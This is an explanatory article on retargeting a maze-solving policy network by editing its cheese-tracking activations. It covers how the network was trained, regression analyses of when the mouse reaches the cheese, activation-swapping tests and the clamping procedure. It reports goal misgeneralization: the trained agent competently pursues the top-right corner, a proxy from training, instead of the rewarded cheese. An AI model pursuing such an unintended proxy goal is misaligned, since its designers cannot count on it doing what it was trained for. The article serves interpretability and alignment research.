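# Retargeting a maze-solving policy network by editing its cheese-location activations

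## The maze, the trained agent and the question

Retargeting an agent means changing where it goes by overwriting activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it runs, without further training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this to a network that steers a cartoon mouse through random mazes towards cheese. They found eleven channels in the network whose activations tracked the cheese's location. When they edited these activations to encode a false location, the mouse often went there instead.

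The network is a *policy network*: it takes in an observation, here a picture of the maze, and outputs a probability for each action. The program samples an action from those probabilities, the mouse moves, and the network receives a new picture. AI safety researchers took an interest in this agent because it had partly learned the wrong thing. Its trainers rewarded it for reaching cheese, but it sometimes walks past the cheese to the corner where cheese used to be during training.

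### The maze

The mazes come from Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 small video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorise levels. A program generates each level from a number, the *seed*, so the supply of levels is nearly endless and anyone can regenerate a particular one. In the Maze game, the player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right, and each maze contains one piece of cheese.

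Every maze sits on a 25×25 grid of squares, each either wall or open floor. The part that the mouse can reach is often smaller. Its size varies from 3×3 to 25×25, and solid wall fills the rest, so a 3×3 maze has 11 squares of wall on each side. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a post by Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), who supervised the project, gives these figures. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner of the accessible part. The position of the top-right corner therefore depends on the size of the maze, ranging from near the middle of the image in a tiny maze to the edge in a full-sized one.

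The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. It continues until all the cells are connected. Removing a wall between cells that were already connected would create a loop, so the finished maze has no loops and is what mathematicians call a tree. Between any two squares there is exactly one route that never doubles back, and it is also the shortest. If the mouse takes a wrong turn, it enters a branch and can leave only by going back the way it came. Because there is only one direct route, the later measurements don't require deciding which of several good routes the mouse should have taken.

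Because the maze has no loops, only one route leads from the start in the bottom left to the top-right corner. This route is called the *top-right path*. The route from the start to the cheese usually follows the top-right path for a while, then leaves it and never rejoins it. The square where the two routes part is the *decision square*. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the top-right path. When the mouse reaches the cheese in one of those mazes, we can't tell whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner.

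### Training with the cheese near the corner

Mini and colleagues took their network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) rather than training their own. In the original game, the cheese can lie anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues changed only its placement, putting it on a random open square within the top-right n×n squares, so with n = 1 it was always in the corner. Mini and colleagues list fifteen networks trained this way, one for each n from 1 to 15, and did most of their work on the one with n = 5.

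During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region of the maze. This region covers the whole of a 3×3 or 5×5 maze, so the cheese could be anywhere in those. In a 25×25 maze it covers one twenty-fifth of the grid, so heading for the top right was always a good strategy until the last stretch. Training therefore gave the agent some incentive to learn to find cheese, but a much stronger one to learn to find the corner.

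The agent received a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode, and no other reward. An episode also ends after 500 steps without success, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which replicates a related experiment in the same game. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, which mildly favoured short routes, since cheese reached after 100 steps counted for about 9.05 instead of 10.

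Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains two components on top of one shared network: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation. After each batch of play, the algorithm compares the outcome of each action with the critic's estimate. It makes actions that turned out better than the estimate more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and it limits how far the policy can shift in one update. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes and took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. TurnTrout reports that by the end the agent reliably reached the cheese in its training mazes, so a lack of practice does not explain its later failures.

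### The network and the layer under study

The network's input is a 64×64 colour image of the whole grid, so each maze square is about two and a half pixels wide. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from image to action probabilities, and the agent makes one per step. An *activation* is a single number the network computes during a forward pass.

The network has no memory, so each forward pass uses only the current image. This is a small handicap, since the image shows the entire maze, and Cobbe and colleagues found that networks with and without memory do about equally well in the standard Procgen games. Without memory, if something inside the network specifies a destination, the network must recompute it at every step, so an edit has to overwrite it at every step too.

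The network uses the architecture that Espeholt and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018), without its memory component. It has about 3.5 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across a grid and computes each output from the few inputs under the window. It applies the same weights everywhere, so if an object moves left in the image, the pattern it produces moves left too.

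The 15 layers are grouped into three "IMPALA blocks" of five. Each block starts with one convolution and a pooling step, which halves the height and width of the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two *residual blocks* follow, each of which runs two more convolutions and adds the result to its own input. A table in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) lists the same sequence for a close relative of this network. With a 64×64 image, the grids shrink to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. The first layer that connects every position to every other comes after the third block.

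The network has 15 outputs because all the Procgen games share one set of controls. Most are redundant in the maze. Turner, Mini and others added up the probabilities of outputs with the same effect, as they explain in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a write-up they posted in March 2023 before the paper. That leaves five actions: the four moves and doing nothing.

The edits all take place directly after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, when eight of the network's 15 convolutions have run. The activations there form 128 grids of 16×16, called *channels*, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Each channel lines up roughly with the image of the maze, so an activation in its top left mostly reflects what is in the top left of the image. Because 16 activations span 25 maze squares in each direction, each activation covers about one and a half squares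 in width and height.

Information at this depth is also still fairly local, because each convolution passes it only a short distance. The March 2023 write-up shows that a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only part of the grid by this stage. No activation here can depend on the whole of a large maze, so later layers must do at least some of the work of finding a long route. This layer is therefore a plausible place to look for a signal about where the cheese is, before the route is chosen. Mini and colleagues looked through the 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved. These are the *cheese-tracking channels*, and channel 55 is the best known.

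### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can fail outside its training conditions in two ways. It may bump into walls and get nowhere, or it may keep its capabilities but pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues call the second kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, a term that comes from Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still navigated competently to the corner and ignored the cheese. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the cheese, but going to the corner earned the same reward in every training maze, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. The n = 5 agent is a more mixed case, since it reaches the cheese in about seven in ten of the test mazes where it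 has to choose between the cheese and the corner.

Saying that an agent "pursues" something invites the objection that this is only a manner of speaking. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion, which compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent took. One explanation treats it as an agent with some goal. It averages over the possible reward functions R, weighting each by its prior probability η(R):

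p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Under the rival explanation, the policy is a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal. Averaging over such rules in the same way gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low in the new setting but p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In a simple 20×20 grid with constructed paths, the criterion gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the *old* goal position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.067 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. According to the paper, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and its evidence for the mazes is the mouse's observed behaviour.

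Why would training tolerate this? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a short argument, and their running example is again a mouse, a cheese and a corner. Scale the total reward in any maze to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that heading for the corner costs the mouse anything in only a fraction α of the training mazes. Then a mouse that always heads for the corner falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Real training never finds the exact optimum, only something within a margin ε of it. If α is no bigger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse is good enough, and training may stop there. (It *may*. The theorem shows that the failure is possible and is silent on how likely it is.)

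Raising α works fairly well as a remedy. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the maze, however, agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead had an adversary choose the training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Agents trained this way misgeneralized less, but still did so sometimes.

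All of these remedies change the training. Retargeting is an attempt to change the goal of an already trained network by editing its activations, leaving its weights unchanged.

### What would count as a goal pointer

A *goal pointer* is an internal signal that specifies a target and that the rest of the network uses to reach it, so that changing the signal changes the destination. The idea owes much to John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, whose slogan is "just retarget the search". Wentworth supposes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose procedure for working out how to reach a goal, with the goal as one of its inputs. If so, researchers could find that input and write in a goal of their own choosing, and the problem of a system learning the wrong goal would go away. (The problem of choosing the right goal would remain, as he says.)

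Rohin Shah, replying to the essay, doubted that trained systems look like this, because general search takes a lot of computation and training favours shortcuts, many of which only help with the goal the system was trained on. Another commenter gave the example of a chess engine, whose tables of won endgames would be useless if its goal were changed to hoarding pawns. Wentworth answered that in a maze, the straight-line distance to the target, ignoring walls, is a rough guide for a search and works equally well for any target. The disagreement is about whether what a system learns for one goal can be used for others. That is a real concern with the cheese agent, which spent 200 million steps going up and to the right and could easily have learned how to get there and little else.

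A maze is a good place to find out, because an agent can be drawn towards a place without knowing how to get around the walls to reach it. On an open field, any edit that pulls the agent in some direction will bring it to targets in that direction, so the edit looks like a goal pointer whether or not it is one. If the target is instead two squares above the agent with a wall in between, the only route may start off to the right, go down, and come round after thirty steps. An agent that merely drifts towards the target will get stuck against the wall. To reach the target, the agent has to take the correct branch at each junction, including the ones that lead away from the target at first.

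Even a mouse that reaches its target may not have been heading for it. A reader of Turner's post pointed out that in a tree-shaped maze, following the right-hand wall eventually leads to the cheese, with no knowledge of where it is. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in small mazes, an agent acting at random usually reaches a goal object before time runs out. Squares on the top-right path are also poor tests, since the unedited mouse tends to go that way anyway. A better test is whether the mouse goes directly to targets well off that path.

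Before publishing any results, TurnTrout asked readers to predict, in roughly these terms, whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen squares in at least three-quarters of random mazes by editing a small share of the activations by hand. One reader, who had already talked to the team a little, gave "not possible" a 75% probability. Another, answering a version without the three-quarters threshold, gave that answer 7%.

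## What the unedited agent does when the cheese is moved

To tell whether an edit sent the mouse somewhere, we need to know where the mouse would have gone without it. When the cheese is outside its training region, the unedited n = 5 agent still reaches it in most mazes. When the agent fails, the cheese tends to be far from the top-right corner.

### How often the mouse reaches the cheese

Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 seeds at random from the first million and recorded one run, or *rollout*, in each maze. They discarded mazes without a decision square, where the mouse has nothing to choose between, and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, to study behaviour outside the training conditions. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 rollouts. The rate over all mazes is probably higher, because the discarded mazes are mostly easy ones. They had reported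 a similar rate of 69.1% in their March 2023 write-up.

The program samples every move, so one rollout is a noisy measure of how the policy behaves in a maze. The team therefore also ran the network with the mouse on each open square in turn and drew an arrow there for the policy's net direction, which is the probability of right minus left and of up minus down. In one of these maps, the arrows near the cheese lead to it and the others run towards the top right. How close the mouse must be to go for the cheese varies a lot. In seed 59,195, a mouse only three squares north of the cheese heads for the top-right corner.

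Sometimes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze that Mini and colleagues illustrate, it settles towards the bottom right. The team had expected to find one goal for cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two. These cases also affect how to read the 71.4%, because the other 28.6% includes both mice that went to the corner and mice that stopped somewhere else. The two groups are counted together in the statistics below.

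### Three distances that predict the outcome

Mini and colleagues tested whether eleven measurements of the maze alone could predict if the mouse would get the cheese. Ten came from measuring five distances between landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5×5 region), both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The eleventh was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the whole 25×25 grid.

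They fed these into a *logistic regression*, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. A negative weight, or coefficient, on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. They added an ℓ1 penalty, which discourages large coefficients and pushes unhelpful ones to exactly zero. They fitted the regression on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. The baseline was 71.4%, the accuracy of always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

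Six of the eleven measurements beat that score on their own, and all six involve the cheese. The distance from the decision square to the corner was useless by itself, however the team measured it. After further checks, the team kept three predictors, which together were right 82.4% of the time, removing a bit over a third of the errors. No rule of this kind could be right every time, because the same maze can turn out differently on two runs.

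| Predictor | Coefficient | Accuracy by itself | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Path, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Writing p for the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three distances in the order of the table, the fitted rule is:

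log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405x₁ − 0.577x₂ − 0.516x₃

Mini and colleagues evidently rescaled the distances. If the distances were in maze squares, the mouse would have almost no chance of reaching cheese five squares from the corner, and it does much better than that. If they used the usual scaling, in which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the mouse has about a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, cuts this to about 49%. However, the team warns against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and trusts their signs more.

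Whether the mouse goes to the cheese depends most on how far the cheese is from the top-right corner. In one maze from Mini and colleagues, the mouse makes a four-square detour to reach cheese near the corner. In another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it doesn't make even a two-square detour. This makes some sense, because all the cheese the mouse reached in training was in the top-right region.

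One reader was still puzzled, because convolutional layers apply the same filter everywhere and so ought to treat cheese alike wherever it is. A member of the team replied that, by that reasoning, it should also be surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right. (The network's last layers do connect every position to every other, so location can certainly make a difference there.)

### Why a straight-line effect is odd

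Cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away for the mouse. Training also measured distance in steps, since the discount reduced the reward with each step, regardless of the straight-line distance to the cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that an optimal policy would generally depend only on the number of steps. Yet the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seems to matter even after the regression controls for path length. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it, even though the network sees the whole maze at once.

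This would fit how a convolutional network works. Each layer spreads information a short way across the picture, through walls as easily as along corridors. Cheese that is close to the mouse in the picture can therefore affect the network's computation around the mouse at an earlier layer than distant cheese can, regardless of the route through the maze.

The distance from cheese to corner provides firmer evidence of the same kind. The straight-line distance by itself predicts the outcome with 77.3% accuracy, while the distance along the corridors reaches only 73.2%, barely better than always guessing "cheese". So the layout of the picture is more informative than the layout of the corridors, at least for this pair of landmarks.

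The length of the path to the cheese also matters. To test this beyond correlation, the team compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer walk from the decision square to the cheese in one. The policy was far less likely to turn towards the cheese in the maze with the longer walk. The team measured the probabilities at the decision square, so the difference can't be explained by a longer route giving a randomly sampled mouse more chances to take a wrong turn. Mazes that varied only the straight-line distance from the decision square were harder to build, and the results from those were mixed.

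### The trouble with correlated predictors

A reader of the March 2023 write-up warned the team about multicollinearity. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression can't easily separate their effects. It may give one too much weight and the other too little, and coefficients can even have misleading signs.

The write-up contained a likely example. Its regression used four predictors and reached 83.3% accuracy. Three were the ones in the table, and the fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region, with a coefficient of +1.326. Taken at face value, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues said they were confused, since they had expected the opposite because a decision far from the corner looks less like anything in training.

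To check for the problem, Mini and colleagues computed *variance inflation factors*. The factor for a predictor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other predictors account for. It is how many times larger the variance of the predictor's coefficient is than it would be if the predictors were unrelated. They treated any factor above 4 as a warning. They report factors from 5 to 8 for four of the six measurements that had worked individually. The other two, the distance from the cheese to the top-right square and its distance to the top-right 5×5 region, had factors of about 108 because they measure nearly the same thing.

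Cutting the list to three predictors greatly reduces the collinearity but doesn't remove it. The distance from cheese to corner is now almost independent of the other two predictors, with a variance inflation factor of 1.05. The path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so each has a factor of about 4.65, still above the warning threshold. The table shows the same overlap, since accuracy falls by less than one percentage point when either of these two distances is dropped, but by about five when both are.

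The team defended its choice of three predictors mainly by arguing that their signs were stable. They ran the regression with all six measurements on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three chosen predictors never changed sign. Among the other three, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5×5 region, which was the best single predictor, had a negative coefficient by itself but averaged +0.282 alongside the other measurements. (The paper also prints a positive coefficient, +0.523, for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This must be a misprint for −0.523, since the text says its sign never changed.) The three chosen predictors also kept their signs across 200 random subsets of the six measurements.

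This is good evidence that a handful of unusual mazes didn't produce the result, but it is weaker than 2,000 independent tests would be, because every split reshuffles the same 5,239 rollouts. If that batch was unrepresentative, all the splits were too. A fresh batch is a better test, and the team ran one with another 10,000 seeds. Most of the findings held up, but the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese did not help in some of the new regressions, as the team reported in their reply to the reader. Its effect, which had made the agent look strangest, is therefore the least certain of the three.

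The team came to regard the fourth predictor, the distance from the decision square to the corner, as a statistical artifact and dropped it. Another reader thought its sign made sense. If a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, a long walk to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, and so more likely to choose the cheese. The team's test doesn't really answer this. They distrusted any variable whose sign changed when other variables were added, but a real effect can change sign that way if a stronger one hides it at first. Decision squares far from the corner often come with cheese far from the corner, and that alone would make the mouse seem less drawn to the cheese from those squares. Dropping the variable was the cautious choice, but nobody has shown that it has no influence.

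### A map of the cheese the mouse ignores

The team also posted a heatmap in reply to readers, which shows the same thing without a regression. It covers 10,000 mazes with a decision square and sorts them by how far the cheese lies below and to the left of the top-right corner. Each cell's colour shows the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese. Mini and colleagues report perfect performance in the top-right 5×5 patch, where the cheese lay in training, and a clear relationship between success and distance from the corner outside that patch. The relationship isn't linear, so a regression that adds up distances can only approximate it. False cheese locations written into the network show a similar regional pattern.

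The heatmap has a weakness that its makers partly acknowledge. Cheese can be close to the corner in a maze of any size, but it can be far from the corner only in a large maze. The far cells therefore contain only large mazes, where routes tend to be longer as well, and the heatmap can't separate the two. (The far cells also hold fewer mazes. After the team grouped cells into 5×5 patches, the smallest patch had 35.)

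In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in their own version of the game, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and recorded the agent's average score for each. When few of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner, agents given ordinary training ignored it in many positions. They ignored it in fewer positions as the share of such mazes grew, and ordinary training stopped producing the failure when the share reached about 10%.

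### Other networks and other learners

To check whether the n = 5 agent was unusual, Mini and colleagues fitted the three-predictor regression to each of the thirteen networks from n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out n = 1 and n = 2 because those agents never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

The coefficients on distance from cheese to corner and on path distance from decision square to cheese were clearly negative in all thirteen. The coefficient on straight-line distance from decision square to cheese was less consistent: it was negative in nine (two of them very close to zero), exactly zero in three and positive in one. The agent is still drawn to the corner after much broader training. For n = 15, where the cheese could appear in more than a third of the largest mazes, the coefficient on distance to the corner was −1.726, larger in magnitude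 than for n = 5.

The n = 5 row illustrates the multicollinearity problem. In this smaller sample, the coefficients are −0.348 for path distance and −0.745 for straight-line distance, compared with −0.577 and −0.516 in the main analysis. Both pairs add up to −1.093, so the estimated total effect of closeness to the cheese is the same, but the regression can't reliably separate the effects of the two distances.

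All of these agents share one architecture and one training algorithm. In April 2023 a reader suggested that the behaviour came from a weak learner, and forecast that DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment as well as a policy, would do much better in the same training mazes. Turner doubted that the existing network was too weak, because one with a quarter of the channels in each layer had learned to get the cheese every time in training. He said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 found cheese placed anywhere in the maze more than 90% of the time, and very surprised if it did so more than 99% of the time. The reader then offered even odds on more than 90% and put the chance of more than 99% at one in five.

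The forecast remains untested. A better learner would presumably master the training mazes sooner, but training never rewards an agent for crossing the maze to reach cheese far from the corner. Whether a better learner would go to that cheese depends on how it generalizes.

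## Swapping activations between mazes to test what the eleven channels carry

The unedited agent reaches the cheese in most mazes, so its network must carry the cheese's position from the image to the choice of action. To find out where, Ulisse Mini wrote a maze editor for moving the cheese by hand, and Alexander Turner wrote a display of the network's activations that updated as the maze changed.

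### How the team found the channels

The team had already compared activations in the same maze with and without cheese, so they knew which channels the cheese affected. Peli Grietzer looked through these and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved left in the editor, the positive patch moved left too.

In a convolutional network, any effect the cheese has on a channel moves with the cheese, so a patch of activation that follows the cheese does not by itself show that later layers use the channel. Grietzer also set all of channel 55 to zero. In the arrow maps for dozens of mazes, the mouse's attraction to cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he saw no other effect.

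A small effect makes sense if other channels carry the same information. The eleven cheese-tracking channels are 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Because the team chose them by eye, the list may include channels that hardly matter and omit some that encode the cheese's position less visibly. Mini used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found evidence that later layers use two of the eleven, channels 42 and 55, in different ways.

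### The hypothesis and the test

Setting a channel to zero is a crude way to learn what it does. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, zeroed channels in the last convolutional layer and warned that the method suits only channels that are often near zero. One channel in that layer normally had a total activation between about 20 and 55. If the mouse behaves differently with that channel at zero, the cause may simply be that later layers received a value outside the normal range.

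Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends swapping activations instead. The researcher states which feature of the input a part of the network depends on, then replaces that part's activations with those it computes for a different input that shares the feature. If the hypothesis is right, the network's behaviour should stay the same. Because the network really produces the replacement values, they are less likely to disrupt it just by being unusual.

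Mini and colleagues hypothesised that the eleven channels depend only on where the cheese is in the image. Let x be the image and c(x) the cheese's position in it. Let h₁₁(x) be the activations of the eleven channels and h₁₁₇(x) those of the other 117. The later layers, F, turn both into action probabilities:

π(x) = F(h₁₁(x), h₁₁₇(x))

The hypothesis is that h₁₁(x) = f(c(x)) for some function f. If so, then for any other maze x′ with cheese in the same place,

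F(h₁₁(x′), h₁₁₇(x)) = F(h₁₁(x), h₁₁₇(x))

The test checks only this second equation. The eleven channels could therefore vary with the walls and still pass, as long as the later layers ignored the variation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a target maze and record the policy's action probabilities with the mouse on each open square.
2. Generate a donor maze from a random seed, with its cheese either at the same position in the image or at a random one.
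3. Run the network on the donor maze and save the activations of the eleven channels, 2,816 numbers in all.
4. Put the mouse on each open square of the target maze again. In each forward pass, overwrite the eleven channels with the saved values, leave the other 117 alone and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the new action probabilities with the recorded ones.

When the donor's cheese was in the same place, the arrow maps hardly changed. When it was somewhere else, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese had moved there, at least if the new position was near the top-right corner. When the donor's cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse went to the top right instead in most examples.

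The unedited agent often ignores real cheese far from the top-right corner, so these failures fit the hypothesis. They also make the pictures less informative, because a mouse that goes to the top right after a swap may be responding to the donor's cheese, or it may have lost track of the real cheese and gone where it usually goes.

### Changes at the decision square

Mini and colleagues then counted how often a swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, donors with cheese in a different place changed it in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for donors with cheese in the same place. The sampling error is about 7 percentage points on the 40% and 4 on the 11%, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

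Even if the hypothesis were exactly right, the swap wouldn't change the action every time. A mouse already heading to the corner may keep going there, and the donor maze's cheese may lie in the same direction as the real cheese. The natural upper limit is how often moving the real cheese changes the action, but the paper doesn't report this, so it's hard to say whether 40% is high or low.

### Changes averaged over the whole maze

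The team also measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all the open squares. The paper describes this as the total-variation distance, which for a single square s is

½ Σₐ |π_swapped(a | s) − π_original(a | s)|

It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the policy goes from certainty about one action to certainty about another. As a control, the team did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the remaining 117. These are the averages over the first 30 seeds:

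| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the donor's cheese made a difference for the cheese-tracking channels and almost none for the control channels. This supports the hypothesis, because if the network had spread the cheese's position over most of the layer, the control channels would have shown a difference too.

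However, Turner found the results a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. With the cheese in the same place, swapping the cheese-tracking channels should have changed nothing, yet it changed behaviour more than swapping the control channels did (0.88% against 0.60%). It also caused 70% as much change as swapping in activations from donors with randomly placed cheese, though only 28% as much at the decision square.

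The team thought they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They checked this with one randomly chosen channel, number 52. Swapping it changed the action probabilities by 0.06% wherever the donor's cheese was, while swapping channel 55 changed them by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and 0.31% when it was elsewhere. One channel isn't much evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since the team found channel 55 by looking at channels that respond to the most important object in the maze.

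This explains why the cheese-tracking channels had more effect than the controls, but it can't fully reconcile the results with the hypothesis. If a channel carried only the cheese's position, swapping in activations from a donor maze with cheese in the same place would have no effect, however influential the channel was. The 0.88% must come from something else that differs between the two mazes. A fairer control would use eleven other equally influential channels.

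The table also has no error bars. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should test explanations of neural networks against explicit alternatives and quantify the uncertainty, because even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The control channels partly meet this standard, since their gap of 0.06 percentage points gives a rough idea of the noise. The cheese-tracking channels' gap of 0.38 points is about six times as large.

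### What an average over squares hides

Mini and colleagues also suspected that the average was a poor measure, because many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares. A 13×13 maze, for example, has 97 open squares. If a swap completely reversed the mouse's choice at one junction and changed nothing else, the average change would be only about 1%, even though the mouse might end up on the other side of the maze.

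A reader of the March 2023 write-up suggested a measure that would give more weight to changes that matter. The policy's action probabilities determine how likely the mouse is to move from each square to each of its neighbours, so one can calculate how much time it would spend on each square in the long run, with and without the swap, and compare the results. A reversal at a key junction would show up clearly, while small changes in corridors the mouse rarely enters would have little effect.

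Averaging can't fully explain the small numbers, though. In a maze without loops, the right move towards one target differs from the right move towards another only on the route between them. If the two targets were 20 squares apart in a 13×13 maze, a mouse that switched targets completely would change its move on about a fifth of the squares, and the average would be around 20%. An average of 1.26% suggests that most swaps shifted the probabilities only a little. At some of the decision squares where the action changed, the top two actions probably had similar probabilities to begin with, so a small shift was enough to change the choice.

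The donor mazes may also have weakened the effect. If the team followed the paper's list of steps literally, they generated new donor mazes for each channel. When the cheese was placed at random, the eleven channels could then have encoded eleven different positions, which would be unlikely to pull the mouse strongly towards any of them.

### What else the channels might carry

Mini and colleagues concluded that the channels also weakly influence decisions through other factors, because 11% of decisions changed even when the cheese locations matched. They didn't identify these factors.

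The mouse's own position is one candidate. The saved activations come from a single forward pass on the donor maze and stay the same while the team moves the mouse around the target maze, so any information they hold about the mouse is out of date. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the same layer by treating each of its 256 grid positions as a point with 128 coordinates, one per channel, and clustering the points. They tentatively reported that the mouse seemed to cause some points to separate from the rest. Their method combines all 128 channels, so it doesn't show whether the eleven carry any of this information.

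The channels could also carry some information about nearby walls. Or they might carry nothing else useful, and the swap might disturb the network because it combines eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another. A small disturbance would be enough to change the most probable action where two were nearly tied.

Another problem is that maze size could explain some of the apparent effect of cheese position. As Redwood Research acknowledge, a swapping test can't tell apart two features that always occur together. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, so only a large maze can have cheese near the edge. A donor with cheese in the same place is therefore more likely to be similar in size to the target maze. The control channels make this less worrying, because they showed almost no difference between the two kinds of donor.

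Numbers from such tests are hard to interpret. A few months after publishing *Causal Scrubbing*, one of its authors wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what the method's scores meant, and proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with some further task. For the cheese-tracking channels, an obvious task is to steer the mouse by writing a position into them by hand.

### Positive and negative values

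To write a cheese position into the activations, Mini and colleagues needed to know which values matter. In channel 55, the positive values mark the cheese, and the negative ones, usually around −0.2, form no obvious pattern. They suspected that the negative values were mostly irrelevant, for three reasons.

One reason is that the next residual block begins with a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the block's convolutions never receive the negative values. Those values still contribute to the input of the third IMPALA block's first convolution, because the residual block adds its result to its original input and passes on the sum.

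The team also set every value in channel 55 to −0.2 except for one large positive value at a chosen position. This attracted the mouse to that position about as well as changing only that value. The main difference was that the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive values there. The exact pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little for steering. Their general level may still matter, since the team kept it near normal.

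The swaps between mazes provide the third piece of evidence. At this depth, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the middle only 100. The rest depend on other parts of the maze. Swapping in activations from a donor maze with cheese in the same place therefore replaces most of the negative values with ones computed from different walls, yet the mouse usually behaves much as before. This evidence is limited, because donor mazes with matching cheese did change some decisions, and the negative values could be part of the reason.

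Negative values can be important in other agents. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* studied a smaller network trained on Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects keys to reach a gem. It found that strongly negative activations marked the regions the agent still had to visit.

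## How one activation is overwritten to move the target

Turner suspected that the mouse would follow if he moved the positive numbers in channel 55 by hand, a much cruder method than swapping activations between mazes. Mini and colleagues report that he was too excited to write down a prediction first. Changing a single number was often enough to steer the mouse.

### The procedure

To *clamp* an activation is to overwrite it with a chosen value in every forward pass. The basic edit works like this:

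1. Choose a target square and find its column and row in the full 25×25 grid, including the padding around the maze.
2. Convert these to a column and row in the 16×16 grid of activations.
3. Give the network the current picture of the maze and let it run as far as the end of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block.
4. Set channel 55's activation at the chosen position to +5.5.
5. Let the remaining layers finish and produce the action probabilities.
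6. Sample an action, move the mouse, and return to step 3 with the new picture.

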